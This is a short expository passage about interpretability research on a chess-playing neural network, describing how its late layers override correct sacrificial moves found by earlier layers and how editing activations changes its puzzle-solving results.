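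Even accurate look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the same network's output stage after every layer to see which move it would have chosen. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer preferred the correct move but the final output was wrong. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so look-ahead was still working. Most of the correct moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves.

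Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safe play. When they edited the activations near the end of the network to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 that the original had failed, but failed 129 that the original had solved.

The extra computation in the late layers can override a correct plan, but it makes the network a much better player on average. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated about 600 points above the version that stopped one layer earlier.
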